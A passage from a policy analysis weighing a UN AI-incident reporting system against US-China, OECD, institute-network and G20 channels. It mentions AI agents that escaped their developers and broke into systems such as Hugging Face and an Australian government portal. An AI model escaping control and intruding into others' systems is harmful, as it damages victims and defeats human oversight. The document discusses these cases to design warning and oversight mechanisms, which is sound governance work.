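The United States has not always taken this view. CSIS lists earlier commitments that began in Trump's first term, with the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and a founding role in the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Under President Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. Since Trump's own position has changed so much between terms, his successor might also take a different one.

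If governments promised a UN reporting system in May 2027 and moved at the Scientific Panel's pace, the system would produce its first output about a month after the next US president takes office in January 2029. American opposition until then would prevent few reports, because the system would hardly exist. It could still lead to a worse design, since the other governments would be writing the rules without the country whose companies know the most about these incidents.

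Sceptics can reply that even if the United States came to support UN-level reporting, it could reverse its position again. Trump began withdrawing the United States from the World Health Organization in 2020, Biden cancelled the withdrawal in 2021, and Trump restarted it in 2025. If US participation in a reporting system followed the same pattern, the system's statistics would have four-year gaps. Developers might also write less candid reports if they expected the next administration to abandon the system.

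The earlier American commitments were largely principles and declarations, and as CSIS describes them, none required the United States to tell other governments about a failure at an American company. A friendlier president would not object to the UN as such, but would still have to decide whether to notify China every time an American AI agent escaped.

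## Whether bilateral and small-group channels do better

The four sceptical arguments show, at most, that the UN would handle incident reports badly. Calling the UN "poorly suited" also implies that some other venue would do better. The candidates are a channel between the United States and China, the OECD, a network of government AI institutes, a forum that OpenAI's chief executive wants the United States to lead, and the G20. Each would also have to work quickly, get facts from private firms, protect dual-use details and withstand politicisation.

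### How the United States and China agreed on a channel

After meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng for trade talks in New York on Sunday 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI", according to *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (Sedensky, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal did not cover chip export controls and that China did not immediately say whether it accepted.

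On 24 September, hours before meeting President Xi Jinping, President Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this with what his officials were doing. China's commerce ministry said on the day of the post that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, though officials from both had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. They never held a second round of the Geneva talks.

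The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, and the Chinese government confirmed it a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. Each has a single sentence on the channel, which says the two countries agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The countries also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House expected the next exchange "by November" and China "in November".

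### What the two governments left unstated

| Question | What officials have said in public | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents trigger an alert? | "Serious" ones; in September, those that could affect national security | Nobody can say whether the July break-in at Hugging Face would have qualified |
| Who operates the channel? | Nothing | An alert could sit in the wrong office, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did |
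| How quickly must a government send an alert? | Swiftly, with no deadline | A government could investigate for weeks and still claim to have complied |
| What must the recipient do? | Nothing | The recipient could mistake an accident for an attack |
| May the recipient warn other countries? | Nothing | Victims elsewhere might never hear |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* describes most of these gaps. It cites the writer Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one government might mistake a technical failure for an attack. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. That threshold was more specific, but a possible nuclear explosion is also much easier to define than a serious AI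 incident.

Chinese officials apparently knew about the gaps. In October 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, on what the November talks should cover. People involved on the Chinese side had told the account that time was very short in September, so the two countries would take up specific problems in November. The account called for them to settle which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what should happen to a government that failed to report. It also called for keeping a record of cases to learn how the risks change, which would use the channel for trend assessment as well as early warning.

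Bessent described a more limited purpose in a speech on 10 November, covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release. A channel for avoiding misunderstandings can work with few messages, without the volume and consistent format needed to study trends.

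### Whether the November exchange took place

Bessent had said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, and the two leaders did discuss AI there. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks. None of the three accounts mentions the incident channel.

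Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may have counted the leaders' hour-long meeting as the exchange. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a 24 November commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month. Officials have not publicly said that they settled the trigger, the operator or the response time. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

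### Why both sides of the UN dispute can cite the channel

Sceptics of the UN can point out that the two governments announced an agreement six days after it was proposed, while the UN took 11 months to turn the promise of a Scientific Panel into a resolution. At the General Assembly that same week, the United States rejected international oversight of AI, so it evidently objects less to sharing incident information than to sharing it through a universal body.

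Defenders of UN-level reporting can draw the opposite lesson. If the United States and China are willing to warn each other about AI incidents, rivalry need not stop governments from sharing such information. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) quotes George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who thought the mechanism set a precedent that other countries might follow.

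Both sides make too much of an agreement that no government is publicly known to have used. The six days produced one sentence, which left open the questions that would take a UN committee longest to answer. The defenders' lesson also depends on reciprocity, because each government would get warnings from the only other country with comparable developers and could stop sending its own if the other stopped. A UN notice would also go to 191 other governments, most of which have no frontier developers and so could offer fewer warnings in return.

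Earlier arrangements between the United States and China have a poor record. In 2015 they agreed on a hotline and regular high-level talks about cybercrime, but the talks lapsed after 2017. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two countries need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis comes.

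The channel could be very fast, because a phone call takes minutes. But it gives neither government any new access to what firms know. In July, the US government could not have told China whose agents had attacked Hugging Face until OpenAI worked it out.

Sharing dual-use detail is a problem even when only one foreign government receives it, because each government suspects the other of cyberattacks. On his return from Shenzhen, Bessent said that hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, suggested starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. That would be enough for a warning, but engineers would learn little from it.

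Politics could also close the channel. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and its trade truce with China runs only until 10 January 2027. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump assured Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but an incident channel also has to work under their successors.

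The channel is best suited to accidents that could start a conflict between the two countries. TechSpot reports that in the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an AI-assisted intelligence report falsely linked its cargo to a nuclear weapons programme. Officials found the error while military aircraft were already in the air. If they had found it an hour later, a direct call to Beijing could have mattered a great deal, and no UN body could have done the same job. It is unclear, however, whether Washington would have admitted the mistake.

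### What the other small groups can receive

The OECD has the most developed reporting form. Its common reporting framework, published in February 2025, has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, covering matters such as the harm, its severity and the AI system involved. Countries that adopted the form could combine their reports without passing identical laws. But the framework does not require anyone to report and sets no deadline. The OECD's public monitor still relies on news coverage. The OECD also publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire written for the G7 group of wealthy democracies, but these answers describe how the companies manage risk, not individual incidents.

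The international network of AI safety institutes has more technical expertise. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched it in November 2024, and in December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare testing methods and run joint tests, but they have not published a procedure for sharing incident reports with one another.

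Individual institutes have nevertheless shown that a small channel can handle dangerous details well. In July 2025 the US institute privately told OpenAI about two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This one-to-one exchange was much simpler than sharing among ten members, but it shows that a developer will accept technical warnings from a government office it trusts.

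The US-led forum that Altman proposed in July 2026 does not exist yet. It would probably get more information from American firms than a UN body would, since one of them suggested it and their own government would lead it. China would probably object if it were left out. China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Chinese foreign ministry criticised "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI when asked about a supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine countries. China had just agreed to a channel with only two members, so it seems to object to small groups only when they exclude it.

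A forum without Chinese developers would also lack some practical knowledge. Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council that his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. According to Roytburg, the team used an open Chinese model instead.

Britain's plan to pursue global standards during its G20 presidency would bring the United States and China into the same group. The G20 represents about half of the UN's members, counting the countries in the European Union and the African Union. It has no permanent secretariat, so it has no staff to take an urgent call at night, and it usually works by consensus. The host can also exclude a member. In November 2025, Trump said South Africa would not be invited to the Miami summit.

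The G20 has had some success with incident reporting in finance. The Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders set up in 2009, published a common format in April 2025 for banks and other firms to report cyberattacks and similar failures. The firms send their reports to national authorities, not to the board. The format took two and a half years from the first public consultation to publication, longer than the UN took to get from promising the Scientific Panel to the panel's preliminary report.

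The table compares the venues as of early December 2026. Its entries are judgements, except those in the column on what each venue can receive.

| Venue | What it can receive today | Speed | Firms' information | Dual-use detail | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | Alerts between the two governments, in principle | Minutes, once a government knows | Whatever each government gets from its firms | One recipient, but a rival | Exposed to disputes over chips and trade |
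| OECD | News reports, through its monitor | Same day for public cases | Public statements | Little, since it uses public sources | Fairly low, but China is not a member |
| Institutes' network | Test results that members choose to share | Unknown for incidents | Good where an institute tests a firm's models | Few recipients, with expert staff | Depends on each government's support; China is not a member |
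| US-led forum | Nothing yet | Unknown | Probably good for American firms | Members could choose whom to trust | China probably outside |
| G20 | Nothing | Slow to agree, with no staff to pass on alerts | Whatever governments get from firms | No secure system | Includes the main rivals, but the host can exclude a member |
| UN | Nothing | Slow to set up, but could be quick afterwards | Whatever governments forward | Up to 193 recipients, unless it releases details in stages | The United States opposes a governing role |

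The smaller venues therefore offer no working alternative to the UN. Their clearest advantage is in protecting details. In the earlier leak example, the chance of at least one leak in a year was 86% for the whole UN. It would be about 2% with two governments and 30% with the 35 countries that the institutes' network represented at its launch. The smaller venues have much less of an advantage in getting information from firms, and the US–China channel may have none.

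### Kerry's case for networks

Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, argues for building AI governance from overlapping networks instead of a UN superstructure in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings Institution, 2025). Knowledge about AI is spread across companies, governments, standards bodies and researchers, and it changes quickly. Several networks can work on different parts of the problem at once and revise their methods as they learn, whereas a single body above them would first need a very large membership to agree.

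The argument for small networks suits incident reporting in some ways. Engineers at two institutes can change a reporting form in an afternoon, and other groups need not copy it if it works badly. If one government withdraws from a network, the other networks can keep working. But the same incident may reach three networks in three formats and never reach a fourth. A developer that had lost control of its agents would have to decide which network to call first, and a count that combined the networks' records could include the same incident several times.

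The main reply to Kerry is that the networks leave out countries exposed to the same danger. If a ministry in Peru and a hospital in Ghana use the same vulnerable software as a company in California, an escaped agent can enter all three. Neither Peru nor Ghana belongs to the OECD or was among the network's founders, so they might learn of the danger from a newspaper, or after an agent had entered their systems. They would also have little reason to send their own observations to a group that told them nothing. Pakistan told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology", and a closed warning system would probably deepen that suspicion.

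Sceptics can point out that the eight incidents in the 2026 record with a named developer and a named victim affected organisations in the United States, Australia and Germany. All three countries belong to the OECD and take part in the institutes' network, Germany through the European Union. A small group could therefore have warned every government concerned. But OpenAI has not said where most of the more than 100 organisations it notified are based, and countries with fewer security staff probably notice fewer intrusions.

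The Australian case also counts against the small groups. Australia belongs to both, yet OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal still went to a public mailbox. Neither membership had given the company a staffed channel.

### Small groups for the details, the UN for summaries

A layered design would try to keep the advantages of small groups without leaving other countries uninformed. It could work as follows:

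1. The developer calls the affected organisations directly and reports to its national authority.
2. The authority shares technical details with a small group of agencies that can help, and with the maker of any flawed software.
3. Within a day, the group sends a short warning without dual-use detail to a UN office, which forwards it to a staffed contact point in every country.
4. Every three months, the group sends the UN anonymised counts in a common format, and the Scientific Panel uses them to assess trends.
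5. Once users have installed a fix, the group publishes the technical lessons.

Under this arrangement, the UN would warn outsiders early and assess trends, the two tasks that least require dangerous details. Accountability would stay with regulators and courts. The United States might accept a mailing list more readily than a new governing body, although it has objected to UN bodies with no more power than a mailing list.

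Each additional step can also lose reports. In the earlier arithmetic, where 80% of incidents got through each step, a UN body heard of 51% of them. Adding a small group that passed on 80% of what it received would lower that to 41%. The group might also hold back a warning to protect a member from embarrassment. A rule that the warning goes out automatically after 24 hours, unless a named official gives a written reason for delaying it, would reduce that risk.

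Nobody has tried such a relay for frontier AI incidents, but other industries have. The best precedent is the reporting system for nuclear power plants. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency started it around 1980 for a few mostly wealthy countries, and the IAEA later opened it to every country with nuclear power. Regulators and operators can read the full reports, while the public gets a summary of the main lessons every few years. The system has lasted more than four decades, through the end of the Cold War. But its purpose is to share lessons, and countries choose which events to report, so it is weak evidence on whether a relay can deliver urgent warnings or complete coverage.

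EU cybersecurity law already requires each member country to send the EU's cybersecurity agency anonymised, combined data on significant incidents every three months. A UN office would have no such legal duty to rely on.

A food safety case shows how quickly urgent warnings can spread. In December 2021 Ferrero found salmonella in a buttermilk tank at its chocolate factory in Arlon, Belgium. Britain alerted other European health agencies to a cluster of infections on 17 February 2022 and notified the World Health Organization on 27 March. On 10 April, 52 days after the first European alert, a UN-run network of food safety authorities issued a global alert that reached countries outside the European group. The chocolate had reached at least 113 countries. Investigators needed some of those 52 days to identify chocolate as the source. An AI developer that recognises its own escaped agents would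 not need to search for the source, so a UN office could reasonably expect a first warning within a day or two of the developer's discovery.
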